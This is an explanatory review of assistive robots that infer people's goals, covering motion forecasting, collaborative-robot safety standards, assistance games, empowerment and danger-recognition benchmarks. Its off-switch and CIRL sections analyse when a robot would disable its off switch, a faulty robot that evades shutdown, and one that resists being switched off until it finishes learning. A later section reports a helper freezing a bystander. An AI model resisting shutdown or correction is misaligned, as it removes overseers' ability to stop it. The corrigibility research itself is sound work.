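This is among the best evidence so far that forecasts help people working with a real robot. *Learning from Humans for Proactive Assistance in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (2026) also reports live results, from a mobile robot that carries an object with a person. The robot predicts how the object will move next and helps move it that way, while yielding to the person's pushes and pulls. In a pilot study among obstacles, it did better than robots with other controllers on time, forces between the partners and physical work. The researchers haven't yet measured what people think of it. They also assumed that both partners had already gripped the object and agreed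 where to take it, so the robot didn't have to infer the goal.

### How much distance the robot must keep

However good the forecast, the robot needs a rule for when it is too close. Safety standards for industrial robots use a protective separation distance. If the person comes closer than this, the robot has to stop, and the distance must be long enough for it to stop before they touch:

distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's braking distance + allowances

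The reaction time runs from the moment she crosses the limit until the robot starts to brake. The allowances cover errors in the measured positions of both, and how far a hand can get into the monitored area before the sensor registers it. Take a person walking at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops 0.4 seconds later:

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
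|---|---|---|
| How far she walks | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) | 0.8 m |
| How far the robot moves before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.1 m |
| How far it moves while braking | given | 0.2 m |
| Allowances | given | 0.2 m |
| Total | | 1.3 m |

The person's own movement accounts for most of the distance, so slowing the robot can shorten it only so much. If the robot moves at 0.25 m/s and takes 0.1 seconds and 0.01 m to stop, the distance is still about 0.56 m.

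The robot would risk a collision if it relied on a forecast here. If it predicted that she would stand still, it could drop the 0.8 m and work 0.5 m away from her. But if she walked towards it after all, she would cover 0.8 m before it stopped.

A forecast can be useful without changing the required separation distance. Suppose a person is 2 m away and walking towards the robot arm. Without a forecast, the robot continues until she is 1.3 m away and then stops. A robot that predicts her path can move to the other side of the table before then and keep working. If the forecast is wrong, the separation rule still stops the robot, so the error may delay the work but doesn't make her less safe.

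### Limiting the force of contact

A robot can't hand someone a cup from 1.3 m away. For close work, the alternative is to allow contact but make it too gentle to injure. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the limits depend on whether the robot clamps a body part, such as a hand against a table, or bumps one that can move away, such as an upper arm. Limits on force matter most for broad contact, and limits on pressure matter most for edges. A push of 100 newtons produces a pressure of 10 N/cm² over an area of 10 cm², but 200 N/cm² through a corner of 0.5 cm².

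A force limit also restricts speed. If the contact behaves like a spring and nothing clamps the body part, the highest safe speed is roughly

speed = force limit / √(stiffness × effective mass)

where the effective mass combines the moving parts of the robot with the part of the body that it hits. With an invented limit of 150 newtons, a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 0.5 kg, the robot may move at 0.77 m/s. With 5 kg, it may move at only 0.24 m/s. When a hand is clamped, the motors keep pushing after the impact, so the designer must limit their force too.

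This protection works even when the forecast fails completely, which makes it attractive for a home, but it doesn't make a knife or a hot pan in the gripper safe.

### What the current standard accepts

ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, in February 2025. Its second part now contains the rules for collaborative robots that ISO had published separately as ISO/TS 15066. According to IBF Solutions, it covers guiding the robot by hand, monitoring speed and separation, and limiting power and force. On 7 September 2026 it became a harmonised standard in the EU, so a manufacturer who follows it can presume that a robot meets the legal safety requirements it covers.

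IBF Solutions' account describes no safety allowance for forecasts of a person's movements. The contents list of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) has ten headings under "Safety functions". Two concern monitoring speed limits and monitoring that a robot stays still, and none mentions prediction. The separation rule in ISO/TS 15066 takes the person's speed into account. If the system doesn't measure that speed, the designer has to assume the person is moving at 1.6 m/s in the direction that reduces the separation most. A measured speed can therefore shorten the required distance, but measuring a person's speed is different from using a learned model to predict that they are about to turn away.

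A designer relying on such a guess would also need to show that it is dependable enough. The new edition sets a default reliability level for each safety function, which the designer can change only after a more thorough risk assessment. For a protective stop, the default is performance level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. That figure covers faults in the control system, not wrong forecasts, but it suggests that safety engineers would expect far more evidence than the roughly one hour of kitchen recordings used to train and test AINet.

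The standard doesn't apply to a helper in a home anyway, because its first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes consumer products, healthcare robots, aids for people with physical impairments, and service robots in places open to the public. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concern physical safety, fewer deal with standards, and current research on humanoids is slow to adopt the key standards.

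### Widening the forecast after a surprise

A robot that plans with forecasts can at least detect when they stop working. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that predicts a person's path from a likely goal. If she steps around a spill the robot hasn't observed, the robot treats the detour as a sign that its model of her is unreliable and predicts a wider range of movements. An ordinary forecaster would keep predicting that she will return to the direct route.

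It does this with β, the rationality parameter from inverse planning. Suppose she can step straight ahead, diagonally to either side, or directly sideways, and that a diagonal step takes one more unit of effort than a step straight ahead and a sideways step takes two more. With β = 3, the model gives the step straight ahead a probability of 91%. With β = 0.3, that step gets only 28%, and each sideways step gets 15%. A planner that has to avoid every likely position then stays further away from her.

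The robot learns β as it watches the person move. Suppose it starts by considering β = 3 and β = 0.3 equally likely, and then she steps sideways. That step has a probability of 0.2% if β is 3 and 15% if β is 0.3. By Bayes' rule, the probability that β is 3 drops from 50% to 1.4%. Bobu and colleagues and Zurek and colleagues use a similar estimate to decide how much a robot arm should rely on its guess about the goal. Here the estimate determines how much space the robot leaves.

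However, the forecast widens only after the person does something unexpected. If she has moved predictably for ten minutes, β will be high, so the forecast will be at its narrowest when she suddenly turns and reaches across the robot. The method therefore works better for someone who walks around an unknown obstacle for several seconds than for the abrupt reaches that ManiCast was built for. It can also make a robot too cautious, and the robot may keep its distance all day if the model never explains her movements well.

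### A boundary with a guarantee

Conformal prediction, which KnowNo uses to decide when to ask, can also put a boundary around a forecast. The designer runs the forecaster on recorded movements and measures its error on each one. For a 95% guarantee from 99 recordings, she takes the 95th smallest error. If that is 180 mm, a sphere of that radius around the predicted position of the wrist will contain the real wrist at least 95% of the time, though a less accurate forecaster would need a larger sphere.

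A robot needs the boundary to hold throughout a movement. If the designer sets a separate 95% boundary for each of ten moments, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 50%. To guarantee 95% for all ten together with separate boundaries, she needs 99.5% for each, which takes at least 199 recordings. She can instead take the largest error in each recorded movement and use those errors to set one boundary for all ten moments.

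As with KnowNo, the guarantee holds only for situations like the recorded ones. A different kitchen or a partner with a tremor can break it, and so can a change in how the robot behaves. If people were recorded next to an arm that didn't react to them, they will probably move differently around one that moves aside when they approach. Also, cutting a recording into thousands of overlapping clips doesn't provide thousands of independent cases.

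The 95% is also only an average. If the person reaches into the robot's space 5% of the time, the boundary could fail on every reach and the guarantee would still hold. The designer can set a separate boundary for reaches, but this requires enough recordings of them. With the nine reaches in the ManiCast test, the designer could guarantee 90% at most, and only by setting the boundary from the largest of the nine errors.

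### A humanoid that sits down

In September 2026, Agility Robotics introduced Digit 5, a humanoid for warehouses and factories that can repeatedly lift 50 pounds (about 23 kg). *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that the robot monitors for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". In the company's video, it drops to its knees when someone comes round a corner. Agility's chief technology officer describes a safety system that selects its response according to the kind of human presence it detects, though the headline calls the reaction fear.

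Cutting the power stops an arm bolted to a table, but it would make a two-legged robot fall over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Sitting down prevents that fall. *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* (heise) reports that the emergency stop on an earlier Digit keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest without falling. Agility has also proposed a separate ISO standard for robots that have to balance, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*.

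The announcement describes detecting and responding to people but doesn't mention forecasting where they will go. For a robot like this, seeing people early may matter more than forecasting. If it took 0.1 seconds to react and two seconds to sit down, someone walking towards it at 1.6 m/s would cover almost 3.4 m in that time, so a person who came round a corner 2 m away would reach it before it had sat down.

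## Building in deference: assistance games and empowerment

An industrial robot's protective stop works regardless of what the robot has inferred about the person beside it. Some researchers also want deference to follow from the robot's objective, so that accepting the person's correction is the best way for the robot to do its job. One way is to make the person's goal the robot's objective without telling the robot what that goal is. Another is to have the robot increase what the person can do, without reference to the person's goals.

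### One reward that only the partner knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define what researchers now usually call an assistance game. It has two players, a person and a robot, who both see the room and each other's actions. After every step, both receive the same reward:

reward = R(state, person's action, robot's action; θ)

Here θ stands for what the person wants. She knows θ, while the robot starts with only a prior over its possible values. Both players try to maximize the expected total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight.

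The robot updates its estimate of what its objective requires, but the objective itself stays fixed. If its partner makes coffee every morning, the robot should learn to make coffee for her, not to want coffee itself.

This objective leads the robot to learn, ask questions and act cautiously. The robot watches its partner because knowing θ lets it get more reward. It asks a question when it expects the answer to increase reward by more than the interruption reduces it. It avoids an action that would be very bad under some of the likely goals, because those goals lower the action's average value.

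Fern and colleagues' kitchen helper also had to serve a hidden goal, but their model treats the person being helped as part of the environment. In an assistance game, that person is a player, so she has a reason to teach the robot what she wants. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But the robot might then conclude that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.04, but the robot can infer that she likes both about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50.

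Teaching complicates inverse planning, which usually assumes that people act as if nobody were watching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* explains that what an action reveals about the goal depends on the person's whole strategy. Making two paperclips indicates a clear preference for paperclips if the person is teaching, but may indicate only a slight one otherwise.

### The off-switch argument

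In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues apply this idea to a robot that can disable its own off switch. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The outcome has a value of 0 whenever the robot is switched off, by itself or by the person.

Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits and she knows which case it is, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore gains 4 on average by leaving the off switch alone, even without an instruction to obey her.

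The gain shrinks if she sometimes makes the wrong choice or if the robot is already nearly certain. With these equal stakes, and as long as the robot thinks the action is more likely good than bad, the gain is

10 × (robot's probability of being wrong − person's probability of being wrong)

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Gain if she never errs | Gain if she errs 10% of the time | Gain if she errs 30% of the time |
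|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −3 |

Where the gain is negative, the robot expects to do better by ignoring the switch. Sometimes it should ignore it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. The danger is a robot that is certain without good reason. If it wrongly puts the probability at 1 instead of 0.6 and expects her to err 10% of the time, it will go ahead and get an average of 2, when waiting would have been worth 5.

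For a robot whose estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the general result is

gain = σ² × S − |μ| × C

C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and S measures how much more likely she is to allow an action as its value rises. If she pressed the switch at random, S would be zero and the robot would have no reason to wait. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot estimates the person's preferences from her signals. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

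Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible. The robot would wait more often but choose worse actions to propose, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions available. Their game also has no penalty for waiting. In a kitchen, each proposal interrupts someone, as questions do in Horvitz's rule for asking them. If the penalty for an interruption were 5 in the example, the robot would do better to act.

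### Errors in the robot's objective

The argument assumes that the robot is uncertain about the right things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can violate this assumption. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. In 10% of cases, the robot's reward function has the wrong sign, and it values the risky action at 2 or 54. It then prefers the risky action whatever she wants, so her pressing the off switch gives it no reason to stop. She therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases, or 2.5 on average, which is more than she could gain in the others.

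Watching the person can't correct this fault, just as it can't correct a goal missing from a robot arm's list. Carey considers making shutdown automatic instead of leaving it to the robot's judgement. The person can then order the safe action and switch off any robot that disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the situation in which the switch works if it can. Rewarding robots for shutting down doesn't solve this either, because robots without the fault may then switch themselves off.

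One reply, in the online discussion *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, is that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, although some are more fragile than others. This is true, but people need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong. Carey would rather rely on one small module that engineers can verify than on a correct description of everything a person might want. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also keeps safety separate, but does so by ranking several rewards in strict order of priority, so that the robot considers its task only after the safety requirements. For a home robot, the simplest version of Carey's advice is a physical stop that doesn't depend on the robot's beliefs.

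### When the robot has learned all it can

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what the person wants by other means, and then decide for itself. Critics have developed this into a broader objection called the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a dispute between MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, and CHAI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley.

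According to the objection, a robot defers only while it can still learn from its partner's reactions. Once it has learned all it can, it acts on its final estimate of what she wants. If its starting assumptions ruled out what she really wants, that estimate is wrong and the robot no longer has a reason to listen to her. A robot that foresees this could resist being switched off even before it has finished learning, so that it can finish and then act.

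Defenders reply that if the starting assumptions include the truth, a robot that has learned everything will also know when its partner would be right to stop it. The objection then becomes Carey's problem of wrong assumptions. They add that no real robot is close to having learned everything. Both replies are reasonable, but the first means that safety depends on getting the assumptions right. In a home, a partner's goal for this evening is always somewhat uncertain, so a helper will usually have something to learn from her. It could still become certain of a false general assumption, such as that she always wants the counters clear.

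### AssistanceZero: helping to build a house

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only for tiny problems, with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version of Minecraft in which a player builds a house and a helper has to work out what it should look like. The building area has 1,100 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The player and helper both gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal and lose 1 point for each wrong one.

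There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with 661 in the NOPA test. But they are all arrangements of blocks, and the ones tested are houses that people had designed, so the helper never has to recognise a different kind of chore. Some help also requires little knowledge of the goal, such as digging out a foundation once the player has outlined it.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard trial-and-error learning method. Early in training, most of the helper's placements were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own actions helped a little, but they warn that this could be dangerous, because the helper would get more reward by stopping the player from placing blocks and placing them itself.

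AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. Its neural network has four outputs:

- which action the helper should take
- how much reward will follow
- how likely each block type is at each position in the finished house
- what the player will do next.

The third output lets the network predict only 11,000 probabilities instead of one for every possible house. If it gives planks a probability of 0.7 at an empty position, placing planks there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. Monte Carlo tree search, which the partner in Watch-And-Help also uses to plan, combines these predictions to choose actions. The network then trains on the actions selected by the search, the simulated player's actions and the actual house, and the cycle repeats.

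With the first simulated player, the AssistanceZero helper built 27.0% of the house, compared with 7.2% for the best version of PPO. The helper did just as well when the researchers turned the search off after training, so the network had learned to make good choices without planning.

The simulated player mattered too. Players trained purely to earn points built 96% or more of a house in five minutes, while real people built 42%, and helpers trained with these players did worst. The researchers therefore recorded five people in 18 sessions, trained a network to imitate them, and added search to correct its mistakes. This player built 44% in five minutes. The researchers used it to compare AssistanceZero with two other ways of training a helper:

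| Helper | House completed | Player's actions | Built by helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts what the player would do next | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The imitating helper had only nine recorded sessions of the expert to learn from, so a larger dataset might narrow the gap.

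Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating helper, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating helper and 4.0 for the expert. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

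This is good evidence that a helper can learn to accept correction without a special rule for it. But breaking a block takes one click, and the study didn't test whether the helper would let a player switch it off. The player also saw the finished house as a transparent blueprint, while people in a kitchen often decide as they go.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses an assistance game to decide when a language-model agent should ask a question, but it assumes that the user leaves all other actions to the agent. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person and an assistant who face a new situation each round that only the person can see. They prove that the pair can learn to earn, on average, at least about 63% of the reward from the best joint strategy.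 However, both must follow the researchers' algorithms, which is a lot to ask of a person doing everyday tasks.

### Helping without guessing the goal

When a helper moves a box out of a hallway, its partner can more easily reach any room down that hallway. This kind of help increases the partner's empowerment, which *AvE* (2020) defines as the logarithm of the number of distinguishable situations a person can reach. If the partner can reach eight, her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the box cuts her off from four of them, it is 2 bits, so moving the box adds 1 bit wherever she is going.

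Counting situations takes too long in all but the simplest settings, so *AvE* instead simulates random actions and measures how widely the results vary. In a user study, the method helped people control a simulated system.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) instead measures how much the person's actual choices affect what happens later:

effective empowerment = average of log₂(P(later situation | her action) / P(later situation))

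Suppose she is equally likely to choose the left or the right door. If each leads to a different room, her choice determines where she ends up, and the value is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. If both doors are stuck, she stays in the hall whatever she does, and the value is zero. The helper needs to observe her actions, but it doesn't have to know which room she wants.

The method estimates this value with neural networks that learn to match situations with what followed them. The helper's reward is the difference between a prediction that takes the person's action into account and one that ignores it, so the helper learns to create situations in which her action matters.

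In a grid world with two movable obstacles, the new method and *AvE* did about equally well. With more obstacles, the new method did much better, while *AvE* did worse than a helper that moved the obstacles at random. The researchers also tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated partner trained to imitate people. The table shows the average score.

| Kitchen | New method | Inferring the partner's reward | *AvE* | Random helper |
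|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The helper that inferred its partner's reward did no better than the random one in two of the three kitchens, so the results don't show that empowerment would beat a good goal-inferring helper. None of the Overcooked scores comes from tests with real people. When Puig and colleagues tested an empowerment-based helper against NOPA in a simulated home, it saved little time.

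The 2024 paper also proves that, over a long enough time, more empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum for the average reward a person can achieve. The proof assumes that the person is equally likely to want any situation. In a home, she would be as likely to want the forks in the fridge as on the table.

Empowerment can also conflict with a goal that reduces a person's options. The paper gives the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which limits where they can go on holiday. Similarly, someone who makes an omelette with the last eggs can no longer boil or bake them, so a helper that values keeping options open has a reason to delay the cooking.

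### Helping one person at another's expense

Homes often have more than one occupant. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and a helper in small grid worlds with movable boxes. They trained the helper either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer and serve her goal. They then checked whether the bystander had less influence over events than with a helper that acted at random. The table shows how often the bystander had less influence, out of 100 layouts for each set of abilities.

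| What the helper can do | Empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Also freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two objectives was significant only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring helper froze the bystander because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment calculation assumed that he would move at random, so the helper using it had less reason to stop him. The comparison may also make the helpers in the last row look better than they are, since a random helper sometimes freezes the bystander too.

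The helper caused some of the harm by doing nothing. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the helper didn't move the box because the user never needed to go that way. In another, the helper stopped on the spot the bystander was trying to reach.

These worlds were only five squares wide, so obstruction was probably much more common than it would be in a house. Even a small decrease in the bystander's influence counted as obstruction. But the cause would be the same in a home, because neither objective gave any weight to the bystander.

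Yang and colleagues also tested a joint objective that adds the bystander's empowerment to the user's. Among 106 layouts where the original empowerment helper had reduced the bystander's influence, the joint objective increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward, and the method does not determine how much weight each person should get.

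*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) shows that when a helper serves several people with conflicting wishes, they may have a reason to mislead it. Someone who wants the room at 22 degrees might set the heating to 25 to offset a partner who prefers 19. The person who exaggerates then has to sit in a room that is too warm, and the paper explores how far having to act against one's own preferences discourages people from misleading the helper.

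### Which approach suits which job

An assistance game suits chores with a recognisable result, such as laying a table, when the partner is nearby and can easily reverse a mistake. The helper can then learn a lot from her corrections without much trouble for her. The approach also needs a realistic model of how she behaves. AssistanceZero's model covers only people building houses in a video game, so a home would require a broader one.

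Empowerment is more useful when the helper has little idea of the goal but can see what is in the person's way, such as the obstacles that blocked the wheelchair user in the CHAIC challenge. It is a poor guide to finishing a job, because finishing usually means giving up other options. A helper could clear paths while it is unsure of the goal and switch to pursuing the goal once the evidence is strong, but it would still need a rule that protects everyone else in the home.

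## What goes wrong when a physical assistant misreads a goal

A helper that misreads a goal can harm the person it is helping and others nearby. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes an imagined care home in 2036, where a resident asks a robot to run her a bath, "nice and toasty". She presumably wants to be comfortably warm. If the robot infers that she wants the water as hot as possible, it can open the right tap, fill the tub to the right level and still prepare a bath that scalds her. Many hot-water tanks hold water at about 60 °C, which can burn skin within seconds.

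### Separating goal errors from other faults

The resident could also get a scalding bath from a robot that understood her perfectly.

| Kind of fault | How it leads to a scalding bath | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The robot runs the water at 55 °C because it infers that she wants it very hot | a question, or better inference |
| Perception | It aims for 38 °C, but steam on its camera makes it misread the thermometer | a better sensor |
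| Control | It reads the thermometer correctly but turns the hot tap off too late | faster control |
| Mechanical | The tap slips in its gripper and the hot water keeps running | a better gripper |

One way to recognise a goal error is to ask whether the robot would still have hurt someone if it had carried out its plan exactly. If so, better sensors and motors would not have helped.

An accident alone rarely reveals its cause. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot may have used an outdated estimate of the cup's position, chosen an unsuitable grasp or moved too late, and investigators need evidence from each component to find out which. If the robot infers goals, that evidence must include how likely it rated each possible goal at the time. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a set of safety tests for robot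 models, similarly tests physical hazards, such as too much force, separately from ambiguous instructions and from vision failures, such as a blocked view.

Reliability figures often leave out goal errors. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day. If one in a thousand of those mistakes hurt someone, there would be an injury every ten days. But a robot that runs a scalding bath on purpose makes every movement as planned, so a count of failed movements would not include that error.

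### Wrong goals carried out well

The mildest harm is wasted work. In *Watch-And-Help*, a helper with a random goal came into conflict with its partner in 40% of episodes, but the partner lost only time. A real person can also lose some independence. Suppose a woman in a wheelchair puts her grabber on the counter while she lays out the forks. The robot infers that she has finished with it and puts it away on a high shelf. She could have used the grabber to reach the serving bowl herself, but after this small misreading she needs the robot to get either one.

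A mistake with the bath is worse because nobody can undo a burn, and the resident may not notice that the water is too hot until she is in it. As in *Watch-And-Help*, a more capable robot does more harm when it misreads the goal, since a less capable one might not manage to turn the tap.

Often the robot gets the stated goal right but misses a condition that nobody mentioned. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, use the example of a person who asks a robot to "clean the kitchen". She expects it not to mix bleach with ammonia, which produces toxic gas, but she is unlikely to think to say so. The robot could satisfy every goal predicate about clean counters and still leave the room unsafe to enter.

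### What people in a nursing home worry about

In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) asked 23 people, in interviews or group discussions, about a robot that would remind nursing-home residents of therapy appointments and walk them there. They were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. Some residents also saw a demonstration with a real robot.

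All the groups worried that residents might fall on the way. One therapist said that residents often stop because they feel dizzy, and that the robot would then have to support them. When a resident pauses in the corridor, the robot therefore has to infer why she has stopped and what she now wants. She may feel faint, want to look out of a window or have changed her mind about therapy. If the robot infers that she is just walking slowly and keeps moving, she loses the support she was leaning on.

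A robot can also cause a fall without touching anyone, and a limit on contact force can't prevent that. Residents didn't mind if the robot overtook them in the corridor, but they wanted it to pass on their left, adjust its speed and signal. They also wanted it to approach calmly, since a sudden fright could endanger a frail person.

When a resident refuses therapy, the robot has to work out whether she is firmly refusing or only hesitating. Everyone agreed that the decision was hers, but caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders wanted the robot to try to motivate her first. The residents didn't ask for this. One therapist described trying at least twice and judging from the situation when a few more words might help, but doubted whether a robot could recognise such nuances. A robot that mistakes a firm refusal for hesitation would pester her, while giving up when she is only hesitating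 would let her miss a session she might have enjoyed.

The groups disagreed more about whether residents should be able to walk back alone. Some residents wanted to, but one caregiver said that some residents can't judge the danger, and that safety should come first for them. Better goal inference can't resolve this disagreement, because a robot that correctly infers what a resident wants may still have to decide whether to comply.

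Unwanted help causes harm more slowly. Zhong and Schmiedel give the example of a robot that helps residents turn on the light. Residents may appreciate the convenience, but relying on a robot for simple tasks could reduce mental stimulation and gradually erode their autonomy. Measured by speedup, every use would be a success. The robot has correctly inferred that residents want the light on but has missed their longer-term goal of remaining able to do such things themselves.

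These accounts describe what people fear from a planned robot, so they can't establish how often those harms would happen. They come from a single project with only five residents. They are useful mainly for identifying harms that measuring time saved or force applied would miss.

### Profiles and bystanders

To infer people's goals, a helper has to collect information about them, which can harm them even if every inference is correct. Learning a routine means recording when someone gets up, what she eats and whether she takes her medicine. Perlo and colleagues warn that a mobile robot can monitor behaviour, infer physical preferences and supply data for training future models without the informed consent of the people it observes.

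A wrong inference can do further harm if the robot stores it or passes it on. For example, a son might move his mother's pills to another room, and the robot might then record that she has stopped taking them. If the robot tells her doctor, the doctor could change her treatment because of the error, even though the robot moved nothing.

Zhong and Schmiedel describe an earlier study in which caregivers and medical staff considered a robot that watches for falls in a bathroom. When the older person asked it to stop filming, medical staff thought it should stop immediately, while caregivers saw observation as part of their duty of care. The researchers responded with a design that analyses the positions of a person's joints instead of storing camera data. This design reduces what the robot keeps but leaves open whether it should have been watching.

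Other people in a home may have wishes that the helper never modelled. In the nursing-home study, all the relatives disliked the idea of giving the robot information about the family, even though it would use this only to make conversation with the resident. A robot whose only goal is to find one resident quickly also has no reason to slow down for the others it overtakes, unless a separate rule requires it. The goal-inferring helper in Yang and colleagues' grid worlds got in a bystander's way for the same reason.

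### Testing whether models recognise danger

If a robot recognised that a bath was dangerously hot, it could stop even after misunderstanding the request. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose AI models for this ability with a benchmark called ASIMOV-2.0. The benchmark draws mainly on injury reports from about 100 US hospital emergency departments. These reports describe everyday injuries, such as burns and poisonings, rather than accidents with robots.

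An AI model turned these accounts into short written scenarios, each with an action that an assistant might take. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the action is to tell her immediately. A video generator turned other scenarios into videos of five to ten seconds. A third part of the test paired generated pictures with a rule about the robot's body, such as the maximum weight it could lift. People supplied the correct answers, and the researchers removed cases on which those people disagreed too much.

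| Material | What the model had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 319 written scenarios | the most likely injury | 92.3% correct on average for three leading models |
| | whether the risk is highly severe | 88.7% correct on average for the same models |
| | what the action would do to the risk | 74% correct for the best model |
| | how severe the injury would be after the action | 66% correct for the best model |
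| 287 videos | the last moment when a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury | 0.75 seconds off on average for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 164 pictures | which objects the robot may handle under the rule | the models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The three leading models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all from 2025. They were good at naming a danger but worse at judging how an action would affect it, which a helper needs to know before it acts. Always answering that the action makes no difference would have been correct in 38% of the scenarios. An accuracy of 74% is well above that, but it still means an error in about one case in four.

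The models were also less accurate with video than with text. The gap was 40% for GPT-5 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.1, but much smaller for Gemini. Smaller, faster models, the kind that could run on a robot, generally scored lower than large ones. Models broke fewer rules when given more time to reason, but a robot can't always wait that long.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the last possible moment to intervene in 56% of the videos. Like ProAgent's timing error, this measure treats early and late responses alike, although a late one can't prevent the injury.

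ASIMOV-2.0 doesn't test goal inference, because none of its questions ask what a person wants. It also leaves out cases on which people disagreed, which excludes many of the ambiguous situations where misreadings are most likely. A high score would therefore show that a model can identify hot water as dangerous, but not that it would correctly interpret "toasty".

Newer models have improved. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's models for robots were 6% better than Gemini 3.0 Flash at perceiving injury risks in text and 10% better in video. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the company's next version did better at following safety rules and detecting people nearby. It halted a humanoid robot when a person was near and resumed work only once the area was clear. In a separate test of finding key moments in a video,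 such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was off by an average of 0.96 seconds, long enough for someone walking at a normal pace to cover about 1.3 metres.

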